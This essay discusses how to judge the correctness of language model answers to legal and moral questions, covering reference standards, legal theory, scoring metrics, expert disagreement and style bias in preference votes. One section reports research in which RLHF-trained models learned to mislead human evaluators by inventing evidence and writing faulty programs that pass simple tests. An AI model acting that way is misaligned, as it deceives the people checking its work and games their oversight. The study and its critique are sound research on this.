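# Measuring the accuracy of language model answers to legal and moral questions

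## What can it mean for a legal or moral answer to be correct?

People ask language models whether a police search was lawful, or whether it would be wrong to report a friend. The answers usually read well, but checking whether they are correct is harder than checking arithmetic. A statute may settle a legal question or leave it to somebody's judgement, and competent lawyers or philosophers may reach opposite conclusions about the same question. An evaluator therefore has to choose a reference standard to score the answers against, and the same answers can score well against one standard and badly against another.

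A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for each token that might come next, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They then train it on human approval, usually by having people choose between two answers to the same question and adjusting the model towards the sort of answer people prefer. This can reward answers that people like over answers that are true. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Cases LJP Never Sees* as the dominant way of improving a model's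 reasoning. This method needs an answer key, and for much of law and ethics any answer key would be disputed.

### One file, five reference standards

In an invented case, a shop guard tells a police officer that a woman looked nervous and left without buying anything. The officer stops her in the next street, opens her bag and finds a sealed $60 bottle of the shop's perfume, with no receipt. Nobody saw her take it, the cameras were off, and she has no criminal record. Local law lets an officer search a bag only on reasonable grounds for suspicion, and courts must exclude evidence from an unlawful search. The prosecutor's office asks a language model whether to charge her with theft. The model answers no, on the grounds that the search was unlawful because the officer had no warrant, the perfume is therefore inadmissible, and nothing else proves a theft.

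The most obvious reference standard is what the legal rule requires. This standard gives clear answers to much of the file. For example, if the search was unlawful, the perfume is excluded as evidence and the case fails. But whether the search was lawful depends on whether a guard's remark about nerves amounts to "reasonable grounds", which the wording of the law does not settle.

An evaluator who would rather not settle that question either can look up what the official decided. If the prosecutor charged the woman, the model's "no" is wrong. Lu and colleagues built such a test from 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors, which they sorted into four categories: prosecution, non-prosecution for insufficient evidence, non-prosecution because the conduct is not criminal or the law excludes liability, and discretionary non-prosecution of someone who did commit a crime. If the prosecutor had declined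 to charge the woman because the sum was small and it was her first offence, the model would be right that she was not charged but wrong about which of the four categories applied, since it gave insufficient evidence as its reason.

Official decisions are plentiful, but each one records only what one official or court did. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) illustrates this with the European Court of Human Rights, where a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases. The 17-judge Grand Chamber sometimes reaches a different result, but many Chamber judgments become final without going to it, so nobody can know how it would have decided those cases.

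An answer could also count as correct if it matches the majority view of a panel of experts. If seven of ten criminal lawyers would not bring charges, because a nervous look is too little to justify a search, the model's "no" is correct by this standard. The disagreement of the other three is a reason to be less confident in that verdict. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), a test of how well models classify the way one court treats another's precedent, cautions that answers it counts as incorrect may be "not wrong" in law. For example, a model may choose "Criticized By" where the expert chose "Disagreed With By".

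Now suppose that 620 of 1,000 members of the public would charge her. The model is wrong again if public opinion is the standard. A poll would be an odd test of most legal questions, though some law does rest on lay judgement. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. They made this comparison because the questions have no uniquely correct numerical answer. They also point to law where public opinion is not the standard, such as the ban on "unreasonable" restraints of trade.

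The soundness of the model's reasoning is separate from all of these, and here the reasoning is poor. The model relied on the lack of a warrant, but the law in the example requires reasonable grounds and does not mention warrants. The seven lawyers reached the same answer through different and better reasoning. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the accuracy of the outcome from the quality of the reasoning because a model can reach a legally correct answer through invalid steps. If an officer without a warrant had watched the bottle go into the bag, the model's reasoning would again produce "no", but probably every lawyer on the panel would disagree.

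An evaluator has fewer ways to judge an answer to a moral question about the same woman, such as whether it would be wrong to prosecute a first offender over a bottle of perfume. No statute answers that question, and a prosecutor's decision carries no special authority on it. The evaluator can still compare the answer with the views of the panel or the public, or assess whether its reasons are sound. To check the answer against a rule, the evaluator would first have to adopt a moral theory and treat it as the rule.

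### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, using "standard" in a narrower sense than in "reference standard". A rule specifies its own conditions. Patel and colleagues give the examples of a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit and the requirement that a US president be at least thirty-five. A standard calls for judgement. For example, the law requires a grocery store to take reasonable care in dealing with a spill, rather than to clean it up within three minutes, and what is reasonable varies with the circumstances.

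An answer key for a rule is easy to write once the facts are clear. A key for a standard is harder to write, partly because "reasonable" can mean what people usually do or what they ought to do. An evaluator can measure how long stores usually take to clean up a spill, but that doesn't establish how long they ought to take. In the shoplifting file, the exclusion of unlawfully obtained evidence works as a rule and "reasonable grounds" is a standard, so a single question about charging tests the model on both.

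### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

It can also be unclear whether a rule applies to a case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is debatable whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and that whoever classifies a debatable case makes a decision "which is not dictated to him". That person cannot deduce the decision from the rule, because the dispute is about whether the rule covers the case. Hart later wrote, in a passage quoted by Oxford Law Blogs (2024), that when an authority has to exercise this kind of discretion, there is no "one uniquely correct answer to be found", only a reasonable compromise between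 conflicting interests.

Hart thought a judge's decision in a penumbral case could be rational without being logically conclusive. Some idea of what the law ought to be seems to make one decision better than another. *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay*, a Harvard Law Review article on a paper Hart wrote in 1956, describes his view of discretion as a constrained and reasoned way of deciding, between arbitrary choice and the application of a fixed rule.

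Courts do face such cases. In an American insurance dispute, Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". It answered yes without qualification, but answered no under other prompts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that the exercise assumes that one correct answer exists and that a capable model can supply it. If Hart is right about words like "landscaping", both answers were wrong because they presented as settled a question that the word leaves open.

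*Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts an early objection to Hart's account of the core. Lon Fuller asked about a truck in perfect working order that was to serve as a memorial in the park. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. This is awkward for anyone writing an answer key, because a question can look easy on its wording and still be hard.

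Ronald Dworkin's objection went further, arguing in Dworkin (1967), *The Model of Rules*, that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule in his sense settles a case outright, while a principle has weight and must be balanced against other principles. His main example, retold in Shapiro (2007), *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate*, is *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, in which an injured plaintiff had signed away the right to sue a car maker. The court found no explicit rule that allowed it to ignore the waiver, but still held for the plaintiff on principles such as car manufacturers' special obligation to the public. Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in the weak sense that they must use judgement and sometimes have the final say. He denied that they have it in the strong sense of having to reach outside the law for an answer. In a postscript published after his death, Hart conceded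 that he should have stressed the non-conclusive force of principles, but denied that he had ever reduced law to all-or-nothing rules.

The most important claim for evaluation is Dworkin's argument in *No Right Answer?* (1978) that a legal question may well have a right answer even when people disagree about it. Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and the community is split over whether a contract signed on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Lawyers treat concepts such as "valid contract", "liable" and "crime" as having no middle ground. The judge has a duty to enforce the contract if it is valid and a duty to refuse if it is not. Controversy does not create a middle ground, just as Richard III either did or did not murder the princes in the Tower, even though historians argue about it. A critic might suggest a third category, an "inchoate" contract that judges are free to enforce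 or not. Dworkin agreed that a legal system could have such a category but saw no evidence, in the way lawyers talk, that ours does.

A sceptic may find the comparison with Richard III weak, because an event in the fifteenth century makes one answer true, whereas it is less obvious what makes it true that a Sunday contract is sacrilegious. One candidate is Dworkin's later theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretivist Theories of Law* defines as the view that legal rights and duties follow from the scheme of principle that best justifies a community's political practices. People who disagree about values will often disagree about which scheme that is. Timothy Endicott's *Are there any rules?* argues that deep controversy about the content of the law is compatible with law being a system of rules, so dispute alone does not favour Dworkin.

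How an evaluator should treat an answer key depends on whether Hart or Dworkin is right. On Hart's view, the key is sound for core questions, but for penumbral ones it records somebody's choice. A model that chooses otherwise has made no error, so the evaluator should accept either answer, grade the reasons, or leave the question out. On Dworkin's view, nearly every penumbral question has a right answer, and the key is a fallible guess at it. The seven lawyers who think the search unlawful may be mistaken, and a model that sides with the other three may be correct. The evaluator then has good reason to doubt the key, though not to drop the question, and the only evidence about which answer is right is in the arguments.

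Dworkin's thesis has a limit that matters for the shoplifting file. He accepted that where a statute allows a sentence of three to five years, the judge has no duty to choose one figure over another. Charging is often similar, since a prosecutor who is sure of a suspect's guilt may still be free not to charge her. So even a follower of Dworkin could say that "was the search lawful?" has a right answer but "should she be charged?" does not. An evaluator would do better to ask the two questions separately.

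### From single answers to scores

Once an evaluator has chosen a reference standard, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that match it. Accuracy means little without a comparison. Suppose an office has 100 shoplifting files, of which prosecutors charged 90 and dropped 10. A program that always prints "charge", without reading the files, is 90 per cent accurate. This score is the most-common-answer baseline. A program that always answered "violation" would score 69.8 per cent on the 871 Chamber cases on which Steging and Zbiegień tested their models, because the court had found a violation in that share of them. It would score 47 per cent on their 34 Grand Chamber cases.

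It is harder to score well on macro-F1 by always giving the same answer. For each category, the evaluator calculates F1 by doubling the number of correct uses of the label and dividing by the sum of how often the model used the label and how often the label was true. F1 runs from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Compare the constant program with a model that reads the same 100 files, wrongly drops 8 of the 90 charged cases and correctly drops 6 of the other 10. The model has used "drop" 14 times, so its F1 for that label is 12 divided by 24, or 0.50.

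| | Always "charge" | Model that reads the files |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| F1 for "charge" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| F1 for "drop" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

The two measures can differ as much in practice. On the four-way test of Chinese prosecutors' decisions, Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B both had a micro-F1 of 0.84, but their macro-F1 scores were 0.54 and 0.30, respectively. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every case gets exactly one label. Both models scored 0.91 on prosecutions. On cases that prosecutors had dropped for insufficient evidence, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the smaller model scored 0.02, which means it almost never identified them.

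When a category is small, a few cases can change macro-F1 a lot. If the model in the table had identified 8 of the 10 dropped cases instead of 6, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.72 to 0.78. Macro-F1 also weights categories equally by convention, so it does not reflect how much worse it might be to charge somebody on unlawful evidence than to drop a sound case.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 50 at 60 per cent, and gets 30 right in each group. Its confidence is accurate in the 60 per cent group and 30 points too high in the 90 per cent group, an average gap of 15 points over all 100 answers. Good calibration does not imply much knowledge, however. A program that printed "charge, 90 per cent confident"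 on every one of the office's 100 files would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone distinguish the cases that warrant a charge from those that do not.

Calibration also depends on the reference standard. Suppose a model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the search being unlawful in a hard case. A follower of Dworkin can read this as confidence about a legal fact, though nobody can look that fact up. If Hart is right and the case lies in the penumbra, there is no such fact, and the number makes sense only as a forecast of what a court or panel would decide. An evaluator can check that forecast against actual decisions, provided the model was asked for a forecast.

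## How often do legal experts agree, and what limit does that set on a model's score?

If two prosecutors would decide the same case differently, no model can match both. The highest score a model can get against experts' decisions therefore depends on how often the experts agree with one another.

The most direct way to measure agreement is to give many experts the same file. *Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion* (Robertson, Wright and Baughman, 2022) did this with American prosecutors. *Dimensions of Prosecutor Decisions* (Wright, Cain and Baughman, 2024), a later analysis of the same survey, gives the details. The researchers emailed 4,484 state and local prosecutors, and 542 took part. Each read two police reports about a 29-year-old man at a train station. He was somewhat drunk and upset about a break-up, and he had shouted at passengers, begged for his fare and grabbed a woman's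 arm while holding a knife. He injured nobody and had no criminal record. All the prosecutors received the same list of eight offences, from loitering to aggravated assault, with definitions and penalties. They chose the charges, recommended any jail time or fine, and explained why. Some versions of the file varied the man's race and occupation, but this made no detectable difference.

*Cracking the Black Box*, the researchers' summary in Inquest, reports that only 3 per cent of prosecutors declined to charge the suspect with anything. Almost 80 per cent brought several charges, and a few brought seven or more. Sixteen per cent charged him with a felony, the more serious class of crime. Most wanted no jail time, but some recommended up to two years.

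These figures don't show how often prosecutors agree on ordinary cases, because they come from a single case that the researchers wrote to leave prosecutors a real choice. Only 12 per cent of those invited responded, and they knew their answers would not send anyone to jail. Prison Legal News reports that most earlier studies estimated that prosecutors decline to charge in nearly half of all arrests. Either this case was stronger than the average arrest, or prosecutors charge more readily in hypothetical cases than in real ones.

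### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose criminal lawyers as a whole divide over the perfume case as the panel of ten did, with 70 per cent for dropping it and 30 per cent for charging. An evaluator picks one lawyer at random and uses that lawyer's answer as the key. A model that always answers "drop" has a 70 per cent chance of matching the key, and one that always answers "charge" has a 30 per cent chance. A model that switches between the two answers has a chance somewhere between those figures. The best expected score is therefore 70 per cent.

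If a second randomly chosen lawyer takes the test in the model's place, both lawyers say "drop" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say "charge" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 70 per cent, 12 points above the average lawyer, even if it can only predict which answer is more popular. Lawyers in the majority would also score 70 per cent, but those in the minority would score 30, which lowers the average to 58.

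Let p_k be the probability that a random expert chooses option k, and q_k the probability that the model does. The model's expected accuracy is the sum of q_k × p_k over all options. This is a weighted average of the p_k, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For a second random expert, q_k equals p_k, so the expected accuracy is the sum of the squared p_k. This is lower than the largest p_k unless the experts are unanimous or divide evenly among the answers they give.

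Applying both formulas to the train-station survey gives very different results for different questions about the same man.

| Decision | Prosecutors in favour | Ceiling for a model | Agreement between two prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge any offence | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Charge a felony | 16% | 84% | 73% |
| Recommend jail | 28% | 72% | 60% |
| Recommend a fine | 42% | 58% | 51% |

An evaluator who asked only whether to charge the man would find the prosecutors nearly unanimous. Two prosecutors agree on whether to fine him about half the time, as often as two coin flips would match. Requiring them to choose exactly the same charges could only lower agreement further, since eight offences allow 256 combinations.

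The ceiling for a test is the average of the ceilings for its cases. If experts are unanimous on 60 cases out of 100 and split 70/30 on the rest, the ceiling is 88 per cent and two experts agree 83 per cent of the time. A developer could truthfully say that a model scoring 88 per cent outperforms human experts, although the model would only have learned to predict the answer most experts give.

Two expert answers per case are not enough to calculate the ceiling exactly. If each question has two options and average agreement is 83 per cent, the ceiling could be anywhere from 83 to 91 per cent. It is 83 per cent if experts are unanimous on most cases and evenly split on the rest, and 91 per cent if the same small proportion of experts dissents on every case. Finding out where the ceiling falls in this range requires several experts per case.

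The highest score a model can expect also depends on how many lawyers supply the answer key. Suppose 70 per cent of lawyers would say "drop" in a given type of case. If the evaluator asks three lawyers and takes the majority answer, a model that always says "drop" in these cases will match the key 78 per cent of the time. With nine lawyers, it will match 90 per cent of the time, because a larger panel is more likely to reproduce the majority view of the profession.

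### Officials who receive cases at random

Officials rarely decide the same real case independently, so researchers also study offices that assign cases at random. Each official then receives a similar mix of cases, so a large gap between two officials' decisions is hard to explain by differences in their cases.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed American asylum decisions, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Asylum officers decide claims before they reach a judge. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68 per cent.

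Rates like these do not show directly how often two judges would disagree about the same case. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. Fischman works out the possible range in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. If one judge grants a share *a* of cases and the other a share *b*, they disagree on at least the difference between *a* and *b*, and on exactly that share if the stricter judge grants only cases that the more generous one would also grant. The most they can disagree on is *a* + *b* or 2 − *a* − *b*, whichever is smaller. The two Miami judges would therefore disagree on between 83 and 93 per cent of cases.

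The range is often much wider. Fischman tested the method on two US Supreme Court justices, whose true rate of disagreement is known because they hear the same cases. In the terms from 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas cast liberal votes 29 per cent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41 per cent. Fischman also examined 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. Judges' grant rates ranged from 2 to 89 per cent, and two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 28.8 and 51.7 per cent of the cases.

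The Miami figures also show how a model could exceed the ceiling without any understanding of law. Suppose the two judges share a set of cases equally and disagree on 83 per cent of them, the minimum. A model given the case files, but no indication of which judge decided each case, would score at most 58.5 per cent on average. A model given only the judge's name could score 91.5 per cent by answering "deny" for one judge and "grant" for the other. The ceiling assumes that the model cannot identify which expert supplied the answer key. That assumption fails if the case description includes the judge's name or anything that reveals it.

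Charging decisions varied less in one American office. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) studied nonviolent misdemeanours, or minor offences, in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, where the prosecutor at a defendant's first hearing is effectively random. On average, 21 per cent of cases were dropped, and replacing the least lenient prosecutor with the most lenient raised the chance of this by about ten percentage points. That gap is also the minimum share of cases on which the two would disagree. If they dropped 16 and 26 per cent of cases, for example, they could disagree on anything from 10 to 42 per cent.

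Legal experts may also disagree less about real charging files than about the train-station case. *Charging "Handoffs" Between Police and Prosecutors* (2026) summarises a study by Baughman and colleagues of 414 case files, containing 1,340 charges, from one mid-sized county. Except in weapons cases, the police and prosecutors generally chose similar levels of severity for each type of offence. But the prosecutors chose after the police had recommended charges, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than if the two had judged the files independently.

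### Cohen's kappa

Two people can agree often just because one answer is common. If two prosecutors each charge 90 files out of 100 and pick them at random, they will still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level. Thomas and Ginsburg agreed in 59 per cent of cases. The agreement expected by chance is the product of their rates of liberal votes, 0.29 × 0.62, plus the product of their rates of conservative votes, 0.71 × 0.38, which comes to 0.45. Their actual agreement exceeded this by 0.14 out of a possible 0.55, so kappa is about 0.25.

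The same raw agreement can give very different kappas. If two prosecutors each charge 90 of 100 files and make the same decision on 88, their kappa is 0.33. If they each charge 50 and still make the same decision on 88, it is 0.76. Kappa is lower in the first case because prosecutors who charge nearly every file would agree on most of them even if they disagreed about which cases were weak.

Kappa is not useful for the train-station survey because it requires a range of cases. With a single case, the agreement between two random prosecutors is the same as the chance agreement, because both are calculated from the same split of answers. Kappa would be zero on the question of whether to charge the man at all, although 97 per cent gave the same answer. An evaluator needs both kappa, which measures whether experts distinguish between cases in the same way, and the split on each case, which sets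 the ceiling on a model's score.

### Mistakes and differences in values

What an evaluator should do about a split among lawyers depends on the reason for it, even though the arithmetic is the same. In the perfume case, a lawyer who forgets that courts must exclude unlawfully obtained evidence has made a mistake and would probably correct it on seeing the rule. Another lawyer may know the rule and think that the police should be free to act on a guard's suspicion. She weighs privacy against crime control differently from her colleagues, and rereading the file may not change her mind. An evaluator should remove mistakes like the first lawyer's from the answer key, but removing the second lawyer's answer would mean taking sides.

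Answer keys can also contain errors unrelated to expert judgement. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, checked an older dataset of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations, only 652 were. Most of the others were inadmissible applications, so the court had never decided whether there was a violation. A model could score low against such a key because the key is wrong.

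When experts disagree, asking the same people again after a few weeks can help show whether each person's opinion is settled. Two professions could both split 70/30 on the perfume case, with every lawyer in one holding a settled opinion and every lawyer in the other undecided, saying "drop" with a probability of 70 per cent each time. A single round of answers would not distinguish the professions, because two different lawyers would agree 58 per cent of the time in both. In a second round, the settled lawyers would always repeat their earlier answers, while the undecided ones would do so only 58 per cent of the time. Inconsistent answers from the same person suggest inattention or a finely balanced case. Consistent answers are harder to interpret, because people may misunderstand a rule the same way twice or simply remember what they said.

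Discussion can reveal errors that repetition would miss. Four legal experts working with Namazov and colleagues separately labelled three court decisions, met to resolve their disagreements, and revised their instructions. They repeated this with nine more decisions in three rounds. They also defined more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion, which suggests that some of their disagreement was about what the question meant. But experts may also agree because they defer to one another. Fischman warns that judges who sit together may be strongly influenced by norms of consensus. An evaluator can guard against this by recording each expert's answer before the discussion and asking for another in private afterwards. Disagreement that remains after discussion is more likely to be about values, though it could also reflect different beliefs about the facts.

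Written reasons can help to separate differences in values from factual mistakes. In the train-station survey, 63 per cent of prosecutors mentioned harm to the public, 62 per cent the man's clean record and 39 per cent the knife. Two prosecutors who cite the same facts but recommend different penalties probably give those facts different weight. But among those who recommended jail, 30 per cent hoped to teach the man a lesson, and Wright and colleagues argue that even a short jail stay can make a low-risk first offender more likely to reoffend. If they are right, some prosecutors relied on a mistaken prediction, which evidence could correct without changing anyone's values.

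People can come up with reasons after they decide, so the reasons they give are only partial evidence of how they reached a decision. Wright and colleagues looked for patterns and found no stated reason associated with charging a felony.

Without such follow-up, researchers cannot tell from the pattern of decisions how much disagreement comes from error and how much from cases that the law leaves open. Fischman calculates which combinations of the two are possible for the New York asylum claims. If every claim had one right answer, as Dworkin would say of most legal questions, the judges must have decided at least 20 per cent wrongly. If the law left 20 per cent of the claims open, at least 10 per cent of the decisions were wrong. The judges could have made no errors only if the law left at least 84 per cent of the claims open. Asylum judges also decide whether to believe an applicant's story,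 so "error" here includes errors of fact.

### When the majority is wrong

One objection to scoring a model against what most experts think is that most experts may be wrong. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who always agree and are always wrong. Adding a third judge who is always right lowers both the rate of agreement and the rate of error. A model that decided cases like the third judge would score zero against an answer key written by the first two. In the perfume case, a model that correctly sided with the minority would have an expected score of only 30 per cent.

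The ceiling limits how closely a model can match experts, but not how often it can be correct. A model that scores below the ceiling may have made mistakes, or it may have been right where most experts were wrong, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

One reply draws on legal positivism, the view held by Hart that law is ultimately a matter of social fact. Fischman cites a version in which a consensus among judges about how to decide a case settles what the law is, so it is impossible for nearly all of them to be wrong at once. The argument is strongest when judges are nearly unanimous and gives little support for treating a 70 per cent majority as correct. A follower of Dworkin would reject it even for unanimous cases, since every judge might have missed the right answer.

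Condorcet's jury theorem also provides a statistical defence of majorities. If there is a right answer, and each of nine lawyers independently has a 70 per cent chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. The theorem requires lawyers to be right more often than not and to make their mistakes independently. Lawyers who learned the same doctrine from the same textbooks may well share the same mistakes, so adding more of them to the panel would do little to improve the answer key. The theorem also doesn't help when the dispute is about values and there may be no right answer. An evaluator could then score the model against the whole spread of expert opinion.

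## How can style raise a score, and how is its effect removed?

An answer key for a hard question needs several experts per case. A preference test, in which people see two answers and pick the better one, is much cheaper. Developers use the results to rank and train models, but an answer can win votes by its length, layout or confident tone.

### Why approval rewards appearance

Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two answers about the perfume case, a short plain paragraph and one three times as long with headings, bold type and a firm conclusion. Finding out which is right would mean reading the law on searches and applying it to the file, which takes more than three minutes, so the rater guesses that the longer and tidier answer is the more careful one.

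Guessing that the longer answer is better is sensible at first. If it is better in 60 pairs out of 100, a rater who always picks it does better than one who chooses at random. But training a model on these choices rewards length in bad answers as well as good ones. The model can gain approval by applying the law correctly or by writing more, and writing more is easier to learn. Once all its answers are long, length no longer indicates quality, but hurried raters still prefer longer answers.

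Experiments have found people using these shortcuts. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when the explanation included "I am not sure". *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answer whether it was right or wrong, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question.

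Training can exaggerate the habit. Developers cannot ask people about every answer a model produces during training, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site whose users vote on answers. Early in training, a model picked out the preferred answer 82 per cent of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57 per cent when it was the shorter. Its predictions followed length more closely than the users' votes did. Larger models and more training data reduced this. However, the votes also favoured longer answers, so even a model that predicted them perfectly would reward length to some extent.

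### Did training on approval make models misleading?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was for some time the best-known evidence that training a model on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches it to mislead people. In the paper's reading task, a small model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Another was trained with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them.

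In a second task, the model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. In a pilot, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model in training for passing the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval after training | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
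|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed with training. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval of the wrong answers rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the Chatbot Arena reward, and from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the other reward. The trained models learned to pick out or invent evidence for their answers, and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests.

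Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the software had cut the stories so short that in about 87 per cent of cases the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, because the text it receives is usually insufficient and the reward model, unable to check arguments against the story, can only reward those that sound plausible.

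They then reran the reading task that used the Chatbot Arena reward, this time with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the original failure to learn. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic because raters often lack the time to check long sources.

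The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training on approval, where the model is usually given the material it has to answer from. It is better evidence about cases where nobody in the process can check the answer. Some legal evaluation comes close to this, for example when raters compare two answers about a case without reading the case file. Developers can also train for persuasion deliberately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), training models to be persuasive made them substantially more so.

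### Style control

One way to remove the effect of style is to estimate it from the votes and subtract it. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength score, β, and predicts that A beats B with probability σ(β_A − β_B). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so two equally strong models each win half the time. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

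P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ(x_A − x_B))

Here x holds measurements such as the number of words or headings in each answer, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give them. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the β and γ that best fit all the votes. It can separate β from γ because a model's answers vary in style from question to question. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the estimate of γ goes up.

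Suppose A beats B in 65 per cent of votes and the style term, γ(x_A − x_B), averages 0.4 in A's favour. Treat it as 0.4 in every comparison, for simplicity. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the win rate into the scale on which the model adds things up, by taking the logarithm of the odds: ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) = 0.62.
2. Subtract the style term: 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22.
3. Convert back into a probability: σ(0.22) = 0.55.

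A's adjusted win rate is about 55 per cent, which estimates how often A would win if its answers matched B's in measured style. The adjustment removes two-thirds of A's lead over an even split.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this adjustment to the site's rankings. They measured four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

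How much the adjustment matters seems to depend on who is judging. Wang and colleagues applied a similar adjustment when testing how well their reward models predicted different sets of preferences. It changed the results considerably for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's choices, but made little difference for the preferences of trained annotators who followed written guidelines and checked one another's work.

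### The French arena

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 comparisons from Compar:IA, the French government's site for comparing models. The comparisons covered 116 models and excluded ties. Of the five formatting features they measured, bold text had the strongest association with winning. In the 127,092 comparisons with complete measurements, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 20.4 per cent higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and the other formatting features. Adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure as well reduced this to 11.0 per cent.

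These are changes in odds, so they look larger than the changes in win rate. Between two otherwise equal answers, 11.0 per cent higher odds means winning 52.6 per cent of the time instead of 50, and 20.4 per cent higher odds means winning 54.6 per cent of the time. Long answers tend to contain more bold text, and a regression on existing votes has to divide the effect between features that usually appear together, so the drop from 20.4 to 11.0 per cent does not mean that half the effect of bold text was never real.

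Small advantages from style can still change a model's rank by many places when many models have similar scores. Under the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved ten or more places. GPT-OSS-120B, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Legal questions may be especially prone to this effect. Before any adjustment for length, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 43.9 per cent higher odds of winning on law and justice, compared with 22.3 per cent across all topics. Only politics had a higher figure. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking of topics, because some groups are small. Still, people might plausibly rely more on layout when they find the content hard to check.

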